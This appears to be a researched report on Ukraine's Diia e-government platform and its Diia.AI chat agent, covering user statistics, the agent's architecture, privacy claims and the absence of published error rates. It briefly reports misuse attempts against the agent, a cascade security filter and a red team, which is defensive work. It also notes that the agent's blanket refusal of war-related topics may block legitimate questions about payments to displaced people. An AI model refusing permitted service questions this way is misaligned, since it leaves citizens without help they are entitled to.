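# The rollout of Ukraine's Diia.AI agent, from web portal beta to one million app users

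## Diia's app and portal before the AI agent

Diia is the Ukrainian state's platform for digital documents and public services. The name means "action" in Ukrainian and is also short for *Derzhava i Ya*, "the state and I". The platform consists of a smartphone app, which holds a person's passport, driving licence and other documents in digital form and offers a selection of services, and a web portal, which offers more services but has far fewer users. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine runs both. In September 2025 it opened a chat agent, Diia.AI, on the portal. In May 2026 it added the agent to the app, and by about 22 May the agent had a reported one million users. The significance of that figure depends on who already used Diia, how they gained access, and what the ministry counts as a user.

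The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine presented the Diia brand in Kyiv on 27 September 2019 and released the app on 6 February 2020. The legal basis is a Cabinet resolution of 4 December 2019 on a single state web portal for electronic services. The app is legally "the mobile application of the Diia Portal" in government documents such as the ministry's *Пояснювальна записка до проекту постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*, an explanatory note to a draft amendment. This probably explains why official tables and news stories so often list the app's users under the portal's name.

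Diia grew quickly, and by the end of 2020 the app had more than six million users and the portal offered 50 services. In May 2021 the ministry added automatic registration as an individual entrepreneur, tax payments and online registration of residence, according to Ukrinform's *Ministry of Digital Transformation*. Ukrinform also reported the ministry's claim that 10 million people were using the app or the portal. From August 2021 digital ID cards and passports had the same legal force in Ukraine as physical ones, which gave people a reason to keep the app even if they never ordered a service through it.

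Counts of the services in Diia's app and portal disagree, and only one separates the two channels. razomua.media's *Every second adult Ukrainian in the app*, a 2026 news article, gives more than 30 services in the app and more than 125 on the portal, about four times as many. Digital State UA's *Diia Reaches 23 Million Users*, an official page, gives more than 70 services and 33 digital documents for Diia as a whole. The ministry's annual count was 182 services across both channels in 2023 and 230 in 2024, after which it switched to counting software releases. Presumably some of these lists treat variants of a service as one item and others as several.

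During 2025, the ministry added mass-market services to the app, including a winter support payment, a grant for school supplies and replacement of vehicle registration certificates, while adding specialised services to the portal, such as veterinary licences and the certification of mine-clearing operators. A typical app service takes only a few steps. To sell a car, for example, the seller creates an application, the buyer confirms it through a QR code or a link, and the new registration certificate comes by post.

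Many of these services depend on state registers, the official databases of information such as residence, income and property that the state uses to produce documents. If a register goes offline, the services that depend on it stop working. After Russia's full-scale invasion, the authorities disconnected some registers, including the one for people liable for military service, and Diia users could no longer declare a place of residence. By early 2026, this service was available again only for children and people not liable for military service.

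### How a person logs in

Users must prove their identity to log in to the Diia app or the portal. One way to do so on either is BankID, a National Bank of Ukraine system through which commercial banks confirm their customers' identities. According to *BankID НБУ*, a help page for Bank KD's clients, the customer chooses BankID on the login page, picks the bank, switches to the bank's app and enters a code. Oschadbank, a large state-owned bank, has since let its customers confirm their identity in its mobile app without typing card details or waiting for a one-time code.

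Another route uses NFC, the short-range radio link behind contactless payments. Ukrainian News Agency reported that it was introduced alongside Diia.Signature, an electronic signature stored on the phone. According to SUD.UA's *How to Create a Diia Signature* (2026), the signature has the same legal force as a handwritten one, and activating it requires a phone with NFC and a biometric document (an ID card, international passport or residence permit). Users sign by passing a photo check and entering a five-digit code, according to Diia's *Integration scenarios*, a guide for companies that connect to the service.

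In 2025, only 35% of the app's active users used Diia.Signature, against a target of 50%. The ministry said this was because too few widely used services had required it.

These checks make counts of Diia users more reliable than counts of visitors to an ordinary website. Each login should correspond to one identifiable person, which limits double counting within the app or within the portal, but the same person can still be counted in both.

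### How many people use each channel

The figures below count either cumulative or active users. Cumulative users are all the people who have used a service at least once since its launch. Active users are those who used it within a stated period, such as a day or a month. The cumulative count rarely falls, and it can keep rising even when the number of active users drops sharply.

The app's headline user figures look cumulative. In Ukrinform's *Over 21M Ukrainians now using Diia app*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister, recalled the team tracking downloads and logins on launch day and hoping for a first million, and said the dashboard had reached 21 million. Babaiev (2025), in *Ukraine to roll out more digital services for citizens in 2026*, quoted Fedorov on 15 November 2025 as saying "more than 23 million". By May 2026 the figure was 24 million. razomua.media reported that the rise from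 21 million to 24 million took less than a year, but it dated the 21 million figure to the end of 2024, so the interval is closer to a year and a half.

How many of those people are active is a different matter. At the end of 2025 Fedorov said that 1.2 million Ukrainians a day used digital government services, a figure that appears in dev.ua's *1.2 million daily users and over 160 digital services*. Set against 23 million, that is about 5%. The comparison is rough, since Fedorov's phrase covers digital government services in general and may take in the portal as well as the app. (The same article attributes the 23 million to the "portal", which is the confusion of labels again.)

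*Результати оцінки ефективності бюджетної програми за 2025 рік* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's evaluation of its e-government budget, provides a better indicator. The app gained 1.914 million new users in 2025, well above the planned 1.5 million. But only 32.4% of new users logged in again at least five times in the 60 days after their first visit, short of the 50% target. The ministry explained that the year's most popular services did not require people to return more than once a quarter. That seems fair, since someone who applies for a winter payment and leaves has got what they came for. It also means that a good part of the app's growth came from people who wanted a single service.

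The number of portal users is less clear. razomua.media gives "nearly 7 million". The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Інформація про досягнення запланованої мети, завдань та результативних показників бюджетних програм* (2026) lists official figures of 24.36 million "Diia Portal" users in 2023, 27.31 million in 2024 and 30.16 million in 2025. These figures are too large for the website alone and only make sense as combined totals for the app and website. Subtracting the app's 21 million users in 2024 and 23 million in 2025 leaves roughly 6 million and 7 million portal users.

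The remainder of 6 to 7 million is probably a running total of people since launch rather than a yearly count, because the ministry calls the series a "total" number of users. If so, fewer people visit the portal in a given year, and no published figure shows how many. Komersant Ukrainian's *More than 37 million requests in a year* cites a ministry official's count of more than 37 million portal uses in 2024, but that figure includes repeat uses, so one person who returns ten times adds ten to it.

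### Why the percentages disagree

Ukrainian outlets have converted the app's user count into shares of the population that appear inconsistent. glavnoe.in.ua's *Diia already has 23 million users* equates that number with 81% of adults, while razomua.media's *Diia 2025* equates it with about 77% of smartphone owners. A few months later, razomua.media equated 24 million users with every second adult.

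| Source | Users | Population it divides by | Share as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrinform, 2021 | 10 million (app or portal) | about 40 million (implied) | every fourth Ukrainian |
| glavnoe.in.ua, for 2025 | 23 million (app) | 28.3 million people aged 15 and over | 81% |
| razomua.media, for 2025 | 23 million (app) | about 30 million smartphone owners (implied) | 77% |
| razomua.media, for 2026 | 24 million (app) | 30 to 35 million adults | every second adult |

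The 81% figure is based on an International Monetary Fund estimate of 32.86 million people in Ukraine in 2025. Excluding the 13.89% who are under 15 leaves 28.3 million, and 23 million is 81.3% of that. The headline calls this group "adults", though it includes teenagers aged 15 to 17.

The "every second adult" version uses a larger population of 30 to 35 million adults, which allows for wartime migration. This explains part of the gap but not most of it, since 24 million is still 69% to 80% of that population, well above half. The phrase is best read as a loose way of saying "most".

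None of these bases is obviously right. Ukrainians abroad can also use the app, so the user count may include people whom an estimate of the population inside the country leaves out. The smartphone figure is also odd because it implies more smartphone owners than there are people aged 15 and over in the glavnoe.in.ua calculation. The ministry's combined total of 30.16 million also exceeds those 28.3 million people, which suggests it counts many people twice, once for each channel, or includes a large number abroad, or both.

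A survey commissioned by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) provides a separate check on the dashboard figures. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians about their use of electronic services in 2025. According to Ukrinform's *Nearly 60% of Ukrainians use digital government services, most often through Diia*, 59% of respondents had used government e-services that year, up four percentage points from 2024. Of those users, 48% did so through Diia, or about 28% of all respondents.

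The survey's 28% and the dashboard's 81% can both be right. The survey covered one year and asked about services, so it could easily miss someone who only shows a digital passport, while the dashboard counts everyone who ever logged in. The survey was not fully independent, because the ministry was a partner in it. Still, the dashboard is the wrong measure of how many people had recently obtained a service through Diia.

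### The ministry and the Agentic State

The government created the Ministry of Digital Transformation in August 2019 with Fedorov as its first minister, and he was the public face of Diia for more than six years. The ministry's AI work includes the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence. In January 2026 Fedorov moved to the Ministry of Defence, and a deputy, Oleksandr Borniakov, became acting minister. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Кінець епохи Мінцифри* reported that Borniakov's confirmation had seemed inevitable, but that a campaign of criticism hindered efforts to find the votes in parliament. He was therefore still acting minister when Diia.AI launched in the app.

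Both have since left those posts. *Ukraine Cabinet Crisis Live* (Chiu, 2026) reported that on 16 July 2026 parliament appointed Oksana Ferchuk, previously a deputy defence minister, to lead the ministry, in a reshuffle in which Fedorov also lost the defence post. Three weeks into the job, Ferchuk had kept the existing deputies and strategy, according to *Знала Арахамію ще до війни*, an August interview in Ekonomichna Pravda.

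That strategy includes what the ministry calls the Agentic State. Fedorov described it as a state that "anticipates the needs of Ukrainians and offers solutions even before your request". In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*, Danylo Tsvok, the ministry's Chief AI Officer, gave a more modest example in which the citizen still has to start the conversation. A parent writes "I've had a baby", and the agent lists the paperwork and offers to apply for a package of baby supplies.

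### Chatbots, agents and betas

Diia.AI runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. A simple chatbot built on such a model can explain what an income certificate is and where to apply for one. An agent can also submit the request to the relevant system and deliver the certificate. Diia.AI does this for some services but only gives advice on most, so its number of users is a poor guide to how many documents it has issued.

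A Cabinet order of 2 August 2024 provided for an "intelligent assistant" called Diia.AI on both the portal and the app. The ministry later released it as a beta on the portal and as an open beta in the app, meaning that anyone may use the app version while the developers are still testing and changing it.

Diia also has an AI support consultant, which is a separate product from Diia.AI. It answers routine help-desk questions on Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger, and its usage figures do not belong in the count for Diia.AI.

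## The beta on the web portal, September 2025 to May 2026

Fedorov announced the agent in May 2025 at DOU Day, a Ukrainian technology conference, and promised a beta on the portal in June. He argued that the Diia app had been a leap forward in 2020, but that people had since grown used to ChatGPT and Gemini and were now unsure how to use anything that looked different. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025), the agent would help people obtain a service or certificate and find the nearest administrative service centre. In the future it would also respond to speech and handle whole procedures. A person might write "A rocket hit my house", and the agent would identify the right compensation programme, ask for photographs and send the application to the commission.

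Diia.AI missed its planned June launch and opened on the portal on 1 September 2025. Fedorov's team presented it to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy the same day (President of Ukraine, *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects*, 2025). According to Apolitical, an online network for public servants, the ministry built it with its in-house technology company (also called Diia), the firm KitSoft and Google. British and Swiss aid programmes supported the work.

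### What the agent could do

To chat with the assistant, people had to click on Diia.AI on the portal, log in, and type a request such as "I want to open a sole proprietorship", according to UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*.

The agent mostly gave advice. It explained step by step how to use a service, and could suggest one to users who described a problem but didn't know which service dealt with it. *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal* (Kyrychenko, 2025) gives Fedorov's launch-day example of a person whose house has been damaged. The agent suggests the eRecovery programme and explains how to claim compensation. This was less than Fedorov had described in May, when he said the agent would eventually submit the application itself.

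The Ministry of Digital Transformation has given two figures for the number of services the agent could explain. *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (October 2025) gives "over 200 public services", and *A global case study from Google* (March 2026) gives more than 150. Growth cannot explain the gap, because the later figure is lower. The March figure covers only services available on the portal, while the October wording has no such limit, so the larger figure may include services that exist only in the app. That would fit the ministry's 2024 count of 230 services across the portal and the app.

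The agent could also look up some of a person's own records in state registers. Apolitical lists business status, tax group, property, and pension and insurance details. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Just say your request* (July 2026) mentions only sole-proprietor information and the insurance record, though these may just be examples.

The agent could issue only one document, the income certificate. It shows a person's income and the tax withheld from it, and carries the electronic seal of the State Tax Service. When a user typed "I need an income certificate", the document arrived in their portal account, with a copy by email.

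Fedorov said at the launch that five more services would follow "very soon", and the ministry said it would expand the list by the end of 2025. Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, described a plan to start with the ten most requested services, because 20 services account for 70% of all requests in Diia. Only the income certificate seems to have become available on the portal, and it was still the only document listed when the ministry added a voice function there in July 2026. The next three services had launched in the app instead, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026).

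### How many people used it, and for what

Fedorov published the most detailed figures the day after the launch. dev.ua's *Let's make Ukraine an AI-friendly state* lists 4,364 unique users, 19,344 messages, 6,366 dialogues and 425 income certificates, which he said were 23% of all certificates ordered that day.

Later figures are rounder, and most omit the number of messages, certificates or both. The ministry reported 20,000 users and 64,000 messages for the first two weeks, but no certificate count. According to glavnoe.in.ua's *Diia.AI Becomes the World's First State AI Assistant* (2025), Fedorov announced more than 35,000 users and more than 1,000 certificates on 29 September, but no message count. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) reported more than 200,000 users on 5 February. RBC-Ukraine gave the same number of users for March and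 added "over 6,000" certificates. According to glavnoe.in.ua's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national AI agent for public services*, Borniakov cited more than 350,000 users and around 2 million messages at the ministry's summit in May 2026.

| Date | Cumulative users | Messages | Income certificates | Messages per user | Certificates per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 4,364 | 19,344 | 425 | 4.4 | 9.7 |
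| Mid-September 2025 | 20,000 | 64,000 | not given | 3.2 | – |
| 29 September 2025 | over 35,000 | not given | over 1,000 | – | about 2.9 |
| March 2026 | over 200,000 | not given | over 6,000 | – | about 3 |
| Mid-May 2026 | over 350,000 | about 2 million | disputed | 5.7 | – |

The number of certificates per 100 users fell by about 70% in four weeks and then stayed near three. The agent issued 425 of the first thousand or so certificates on launch day and about 20 a day over the rest of September. The figure "more than 1,000" is imprecise, but even 1,900 certificates would have meant only 5.4 per 100 users.

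Curiosity seems the most likely explanation for the launch-day peak. Fedorov had told people exactly what to type, and about one in ten users obtained a certificate, probably including some who didn't need one. After that, most users must have come to ask a question, check a record or see what the agent could do.

Falling demand for income certificates does not explain the drop. The State Tax Service's *More than 380 thousand citizens received income certificates through the Diia* (2025) reports 381,500 recipients between January and mid-April 2025, before the agent existed, or about 3,600 a day. Fedorov's 23% implies a lower total for launch day, about 1,850 certificates, perhaps because demand is heavier early in the year or because the two counts cover different channels. Between the end of September and March, the agent issued roughly 30 certificates a day, under 2% of the lower daily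 total and under 1% of the higher one. If demand stayed anywhere near those levels, nearly everyone who needed a certificate was still ordering it without the agent. In March 2026 the ministry was still citing the launch-day share, rounded up to a quarter, among the agent's results.

The agent can be useful even with a low certificate ratio, because it also helps people who get a correct answer about registering a business or check their insurance record. But the published series includes no count of these outcomes, and a message total does not distinguish useful answers from jokes or failed attempts.

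The number of messages per user is harder to interpret. It fell from 4.4 on launch day to 3.2 over the first fortnight, which again fits a first wave of people testing the agent's limits. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025) mentions that Ukrainians tried to "break" it on release day. By mid-May the ratio had risen to 5.7, but the user count is cumulative, so a returning visitor adds messages without adding a user. On launch day the average dialogue was three messages long. If that length held, the average user had about two dialogues in more than eight months, though some people may have used the agent every week.

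New users arrived at a fairly steady pace of about 1,400 a day in the first fortnight, 1,300 a day from the end of September to early February, and 1,500 a day from then until mid-May. These rates are rough because most of the totals are given as "more than" a round number. By May the agent had reached 5% or 6% of the 6 to 7 million people who had ever used the portal.

The February report also has a figure of more than 1 million people helped, but that is for the help desk's AI support consultant.

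There is little evidence on the agent's quality. An Apolitical case study, written with the help of AI, reports user satisfaction above 80% but gives no sample size. It also cites a projected saving of more than one million citizen-hours a year. At the rate of 6,000 certificates in six months, that would be over 80 hours per certificate, or about two hours for each person who tried the agent. The projection is presumably based on much heavier use than the portal ever had.

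### The load forecast

In an interview published in October 2025, Ovcharenko said the team had expected 150,000 requests a month on the portal, but that it was already clear the number would reach 300,000. If a request is the same as a message, early traffic was closer to the first forecast, since the 64,000 messages in the first two weeks correspond to about 137,000 a month. The 2 million messages by mid-May average nearly 240,000 a month, well above the first forecast but below the second.

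His main worry was the app. He compared the portal's 6 million users a year with more than 22 million on mobile, and said that if even 25% of users turned to the agent, the load would be enormous. His "6 million a year" is very close to the portal's total since launch, so he may have meant everyone who had ever used it.

### Borniakov's 350,000 documents

A much larger figure for certificates appeared on 15 May 2026, the day after the app launch, when Borniakov spoke on a panel at DOU Day. According to dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*, the agent had issued "more than 350 thousand real references" on the portal, out of more than 6 million requests. The English reads like a machine translation, and "references" is almost certainly a literal translation of *довідки*, the Ukrainian word for certificates.

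The figure is very hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. To get from a little over 6,000 certificates in March to 350,000 by mid-May, the agent would have had to issue an average of at least 4,600 a day, after months at about 30 a day. That rate would exceed the 3,600 people a day who obtained income certificates through Diia in early 2025, before the agent existed. It would also mean about one certificate for every user.

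The simplest explanation is that somebody swapped the units. Borniakov's figure at the summit was more than 350,000 *users*. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* cites a ministry update from June with the same numbers, 2 million messages from more than 350,000 Ukrainians. The slip could have been Borniakov's, the reporter's or the translator's. The article paraphrases the number instead of quoting it, which makes the reporter or translator somewhat more likely. At the earlier ratio of three certificates per 100 users, the true total by mid-May would be nearer 10,000 certificates.

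The 6 million requests are harder to explain, because that is three times the number of messages given at the summit. Borniakov said that "a very large part" of the requests were attempts to break the bot's logic, and that the team had to add another layer of protection. If the 2 million messages exclude attempts that the filters blocked, those attempts could account for the other 4 million. The system may also log several internal requests for each message. Neither the summit figures nor the panel report defines a request, so 2 million messages is the safer measure of how much people used the agent.

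### Was it the world's first?

Officials made this claim in several versions. Zelenskyy was the most cautious, calling Diia.AI "one of the world's first AI assistants" able to find services, check registers and order a certificate. Fedorov called it the first state AI agent that both answers questions and provides services in a chat. According to Kyrychenko, Fedorov also said that Ukraine was the first country to use AI to help provide public services at all.

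That last version conflicts with the ministry's own launch statement. In the statement, which UNN quoted, the ministry acknowledged that Estonia, Singapore and Great Britain already had AI assistants, but argued that only Ukraine's national agent delivered services directly in the chat. The claim therefore depends on counting only agents that deliver services this way, and at launch Diia.AI delivered just one service in the chat, a certificate.

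The ministry's later comparisons do little to test this. In *Епоха AI-агентів*, an August 2026 column for RBC-Ukraine, Roman Kyslyi, then the ministry's Chief AI Officer, described government AI in several countries. About 80% of Singapore's 150,000 civil servants use a system called Pair Chat, and a British tool called Consult has saved more than £500,000 in administrative work on documents. Both tools help officials do their jobs, so neither is a rival to Diia.AI. They are probably not the assistants the ministry had in mind in 2025 either. Kyslyi's list also leaves out Estonia. For those three countries, the narrow claim is plausible, but the only support for it is the ministry's word.

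Albania's e-Albania portal may be a stronger counterexample. It introduced a virtual assistant, Diella, in early 2025, months before Diia.AI opened, and the ministry left it out of its launch comparison. If Diella was already delivering documents within a conversation, the narrow claim that Diia.AI was the first to do so is also false.

Outside recognition doesn't settle whether Diia.AI was the first of its kind. UNN's *World Record*, citing the ministry, reported that at a summit in Kyiv on 4 November 2025 the World Records Book recognised Diia.AI as the first national AI assistant to provide public services. The heading of OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry in an international directory of AI policies, also includes the words "World's First", but Ukraine's contact point submitted the entry. Apolitical mentions an award for services to citizens at a European Commission conference that November,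 which is better evidence that the project impressed outsiders than that it was the first of its kind.

By May 2026 the ministry had changed its wording again, now describing Ukraine as the first country whose national assistant "works proactively" as well as providing services in the chat. This description suited the app, where the agent could notify drivers of a fine before they asked.

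## How a chat request becomes an official document

A user who types "I need a residence extract" into the Diia app's chat receives an official record of their registered address a few minutes later. The message passes through a security filter, a gateway that removes personal data, and a Google language model. Diia's own systems then fetch the record from a state register.

The Ministry of Digital Transformation and its contractors have described these parts in articles, interviews and conference talks, mostly before the app launch and with the portal's income certificate as the example. When the app launched, the ministry confirmed that the app version also uses Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for running AI models, and that Diia processes personal data inside its own secure perimeter. The app therefore probably follows the same path as the portal, though some steps in this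 table are inferred.

| Step | Where it runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The user logs in | Diia | Documented |
| A filter checks the message | Not stated | Documented, but its exact place in the order is an inference |
| A gateway removes or encodes personal data | Diia | Documented |
| Gemini works out what the user wants | Google's cloud | Documented |
| Diia queries the register and generates the document | Diia | Documented for the income certificate, inferred for the residence extract |
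| Diia adds personal data to the chat reply | Diia | Documented for the portal, inferred for the app |

### Login and the security filter

Portal users log in before opening the chat, while app users are already logged in when they tap the Diia.AI icon. The login identifies whose record Diia should fetch, so users don't have to type in a passport number. razomua.media's *The State Learned to Listen* quotes the portal's assurance that the assistant needs no passport or bank details from users because it takes the data from registers.

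The fullest account of what happens next is *Building the Architecture of an AI-Native State* (2025), an article by the GovTech Alliance of Ukraine about the work of KitSoft, which connected the agent to the portal's services. It mentions one more step at this stage, in which the user consents to the interaction.

Every message then goes through a filter called Guardrail, which blocks harmful or suspicious content, as Fedorov explained in a launch-week op-ed. Many people have tried to misuse the chat. Volodymyr Holomb, an engineer at the ministry's technology company, described the filter's design in the talk *Defence-in-Depth*. His team had found ready-made filters much less reliable in practice than in laboratory tests, and having a large language model judge every message was expensive. So the team built a cascade, in which fast classifiers handle most of the traffic and a language model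 examines only the messages that need a closer reading. A plain request for a residence extract would presumably clear the fast stage.

The agent also declines questions unrelated to public services, such as recipes or the weather, and questions about politics or the war. razomua.media pointed out that this could block legitimate questions about public services that touch on those subjects, such as payments to displaced people.

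The GovTech Alliance puts both filtering and the removal of personal data before the language model. But Holomb's filter itself calls a language model for difficult messages, and he doesn't identify that model or where it runs in his summary of the talk. If it runs in Google's cloud, the gateway has to come before the filter, or names and addresses could leave Diia during the security check.

### What Gemini does and what Diia does

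Gemini has to work out what the user wants. This is easy when the user writes "I need a residence extract". It would be harder with "the school wants proof of where my daughter lives", which the model has to interpret as a request for a child's extract.

When the user wants advice, the agent draws on reference material as well as what Gemini learned in training. In *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, Ovcharenko described a design based on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The design was meant to reduce hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Denys Korovin, an AI product manager at the ministry, listed the same technique for the portal version in the talk *AI as a Product*.

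Fedorov's op-ed gives a rather different impression. He compared the agent to a well-read expert who answers from everything it has learned, and said the team had fine-tuned, or further trained, Gemini on Diia's services. A system can use both methods, but the difference matters when a rule changes, because replacing a reference text is much quicker than retraining a model.

The agent needs a connection to the services to do more than give advice. KitSoft built one using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to other software. According to the GovTech Alliance, MCP describes which services are available, what information each one needs and what result it should return. In the example, Gemini would pick the residence extract from that list and the request would go to Diia. Diia can take the person's identity from the login, so Gemini doesn't need it.

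A child's extract is more complicated because Diia also has to identify the right child. If the gateway hides names from Gemini, Diia presumably shows the parent a list of their children or matches a coded name in Gemini's reply to the real one.

On the portal, this connection runs through Liquio, a KitSoft platform that developers use to build services from standard components. Liquio already held the sequence of steps for each service, so KitSoft could add the agent without rebuilding the government systems behind it. The GovTech Alliance describes Liquio as the foundation of the portal but does not mention the app, which may connect differently.

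Diia then queries the register inside its own perimeter and generates the document from the data it gets back. The ministry's launch announcement doesn't name the register behind the residence extract. Local communities keep Ukraine's residence registers, so the address most likely comes from one of those.

Gemini drafts the chat reply without personal details, Diia inserts them locally, and only the logged-in user sees the result. The document takes a separate route and does not need to pass through Gemini. If the app works as the portal does, Gemini never writes residence extracts, so it cannot misspell a street name in one.

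### Which version of Gemini

Fedorov identified the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in September 2025, as did the Ministry of Digital Transformation in October. The ministry wrote only ["Gemini Flash"] in March 2026, and only "Gemini" at the app launch in May.

The latest source to name 2.0 Flash is the OECD directory entry, which an OECD analyst updated in April 2026. The entry is weak evidence of which model Diia.AI used at that date, because much of its text repeats Fedorov's op-ed almost word for word, including the statement that a mobile version is still to come.

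The current model version is therefore unknown. Google usually retires Gemini models from Vertex AI about a year after release, and 2.0 Flash came out in early 2025, so the ministry has probably moved to a newer one. A new model can change the agent's answers even if Diia changes nothing else, so test results and satisfaction scores from 2025 are a poor guide to the current service.

### What reaches Google's cloud

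The request "I need a residence extract" doesn't identify anyone, so under each official account, Google receives it with no name attached. The accounts differ on what Google receives when people type more than they need to, as in this invented message: "I'm Olena Koval and I need an extract for my son Danylo at 5 Sadova Street."

| Account | What happens to personal data | What Google would receive |
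|---|---|---|
| GovTech Alliance, 2025 | The gateway removes all of it and passes on only the essence of the request | "The user needs a residence extract for a child" |
| Apolitical | The gateway swaps identifying details for placeholders and restores them afterwards | The full sentence, with "Person A", "Person B" and "Address C" in place of the details |
| Borniakov, May 2026 | Intermediary software encrypts it and decodes it when the reply comes back | The full sentence, with the details in coded form |
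| The ministry, October 2025 | Diia processes all sensitive information inside its perimeter | Nothing personal, if the statement is strictly true |

Borniakov probably used "encrypts" loosely. A language model can do very little with a properly encrypted name except copy it, but it can easily work with a placeholder such as "Person A". If he meant that the software replaces names with codes, his account and Apolitical's describe the same system.

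The GovTech Alliance's account is harder to reconcile with the rest of the design. Something has to interpret a rambling message before it can be reduced to "the user wants to open a business", and Gemini does that. A smaller model inside Diia could do it instead, but the article doesn't describe one. The placeholder account seems the most likely of the four.

If so, the claim that personal data never leaves the perimeter is true of readable names and numbers but not of everything a person writes, because the rest of the sentence still goes to Google. Someone who describes the damage to their house, the date of the strike and the shop next door has given no name or address, but a determined reader could perhaps identify them. Coded data is also not anonymous, because Diia keeps the means of turning the codes back into names, which Google, on this account, does not have.

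Some other official assurances are narrower than they first appear. OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), an earlier directory entry, says that data from state registers does not go to the cloud, but does not address details that users type themselves. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026) says that Gemini does not store user data or train on it, which is a weaker promise than keeping the data from reaching Gemini. In March the ministry wrote that the AI had no access to "raw" personal data, which would fit the use of placeholders well. Fedorov's phrase in Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025), "depersonalized and hidden from the model", could mean that the data is either removed or replaced with codes.

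All these accounts also rely on the gateway recognising personal data whenever it appears. This is difficult in informal writing, where people misspell surnames and describe addresses instead of stating them. Many Ukrainians also write in surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, which Ovcharenko said complicated testing the agent, according to dev.ua's *Social engineering is more dangerous than DDoS*. The ministry's accounts give no figure for how often the gateway misses personal data.

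The voice mode that the ministry added to the portal in July 2026 uses speech technology from ElevenLabs, a second outside supplier. The speech software needs the finished text to read a reply aloud. If the user has asked about their insurance record, that text may include personal details that Diia has just put back. Those details would stay inside Diia's perimeter if the software runs there, but the ministry's announcement doesn't specify whether it does.

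Ukraine's economy ministry instead runs its system for helping officials assess permit applications in a closed environment with no outside cloud, dev.ua reported. The system uses Gemma, a Google model that users can install on their own computers. Deputy minister Oleksandr Tsybort described this as a regulatory and security requirement. This setup avoids the question of what a gateway lets through, but the ministry has to supply the computing power itself.

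Apolitical, drawing on a European Commission profile, reports that the ministry's AI centre named cost, capacity and sovereignty as long-term concerns with a model that runs outside government.

### Which part can cause which error

Gemini interprets the request and writes the reply, while the register supplies the facts in the document. Gemini can therefore misread a request or give a faulty reply, but a wrong fact in the document would more likely come from the register.

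Gemini can give wrong advice. It might tell someone they qualify for a compensation programme when they don't, or leave out a document the application needs. Retrieval reduces this risk, but the model can still misinterpret a passage, or the passage may be out of date. Fedorov acknowledged in his op-ed that the agent may answer identical questions differently, and that a clear request makes a good answer more likely.

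Gemini can also choose the wrong service. A parent who wanted a child's extract might receive their own. This is a small problem with the current documents, since the parent can see the wrong name and ask again. It would be more serious if the agent submitted applications for people, as the ministry hopes it eventually will.

Register errors are harder to spot. If someone has moved but the register still lists their old address, Diia will produce an official-looking extract with the old address. Gemini doesn't cause this error, since ordering the extract through the app's menu would give the same result. The ministry's April 2026 guide to AI assistants and agents warns that an agent working from inaccurate or outdated data can multiply the error, and recommends a way to correct records and block the use of disputed ones.

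The connection between the two could also be a weak point. If Diia put the wrong details back into a reply, the text could pair a parent's name with another person's address. None of the published accounts reports such a case, and the extract should be unaffected if Diia generates it separately.

The ministry promises the adult's extract "in minutes", but the extract will show whatever the register holds, however quickly it arrives.

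### The feedback buttons

At launch, users could mark each answer as "effective" or "ineffective". Choosing "ineffective" opened a form where they could explain what went wrong. By July 2026 the ministry was describing the options as a like, a dislike or a comment for the developers.

Fedorov said the team uses this feedback to fine-tune the agent, and in July the ministry again said ratings would help it learn. In February, however, the ministry said that Gemini doesn't use people's data for further training. These statements can all be true if the February one refers to Google training its own models and the others refer to the ministry improving its version.

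What "fine-tune" means here is still unclear. Gemini runs on Google's platform, so training the ministry's version on rated conversations would normally mean sending them to Google's cloud, presumably after the gateway had cleaned them. If the team only reads the comments and corrects reference texts or instructions, far less data has to leave Diia. The ministry's own guide warns that data protection principles make it hard to justify giving model suppliers detailed records of how people use an agent.

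The ratings are also likely to miss wrong advice. Users can tell at once if an answer is confusing or the agent has refused a reasonable request, but they usually don't learn that a confident answer about eligibility was wrong until an official rejects their application weeks later. Few will then go back to press dislike. The satisfaction score above 80% that Apolitical reports could therefore be accurate and still be a poor measure of how often the advice is correct.

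### No published error rate, audit or route of appeal

Shortly after the app launch, razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) criticised the ministry for publishing figures on reach and speed but not on errors, and for publishing no procedure for appealing against the agent's actions. It asked who checks the agent's accuracy if it gets a certificate wrong, and argued that an independent audit would become a political question if the agent grew from three services to dozens. The outlet's other article noted that the ministry had announced no independent audit, and asked whether someone who received a faulty legal document would have any remedy beyond a dislike button.

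The ministry does not appear to have replied directly to the criticism, but Ovcharenko had already described the team's testing. In September 2025 he said that the team had put roughly four times as much effort into testing as into development, and that its internal test set held 50,000 to 60,000 messages, dev.ua reported. The ministry also had a "red team", a group that deliberately attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

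The test set was nearly as large as the portal's real traffic in its first two weeks. A team with that many test messages could presumably calculate an error rate, so the lack of a published one is harder to excuse. The ministry could publish the share of wrong answers without revealing how its security filter works.

The ministry's own guide ranks AI systems by autonomy from level 0 to level V. It gives Diia.AI as an example of level III, where the system acts within set rules while a person monitors it and can step in. At that level, the guide holds the supervisor responsible and calls for alerts, a record of the agent's actions and a way to stop it. It also recommends that organisations disclose their use of outside models and explain how people can reach a human operator.

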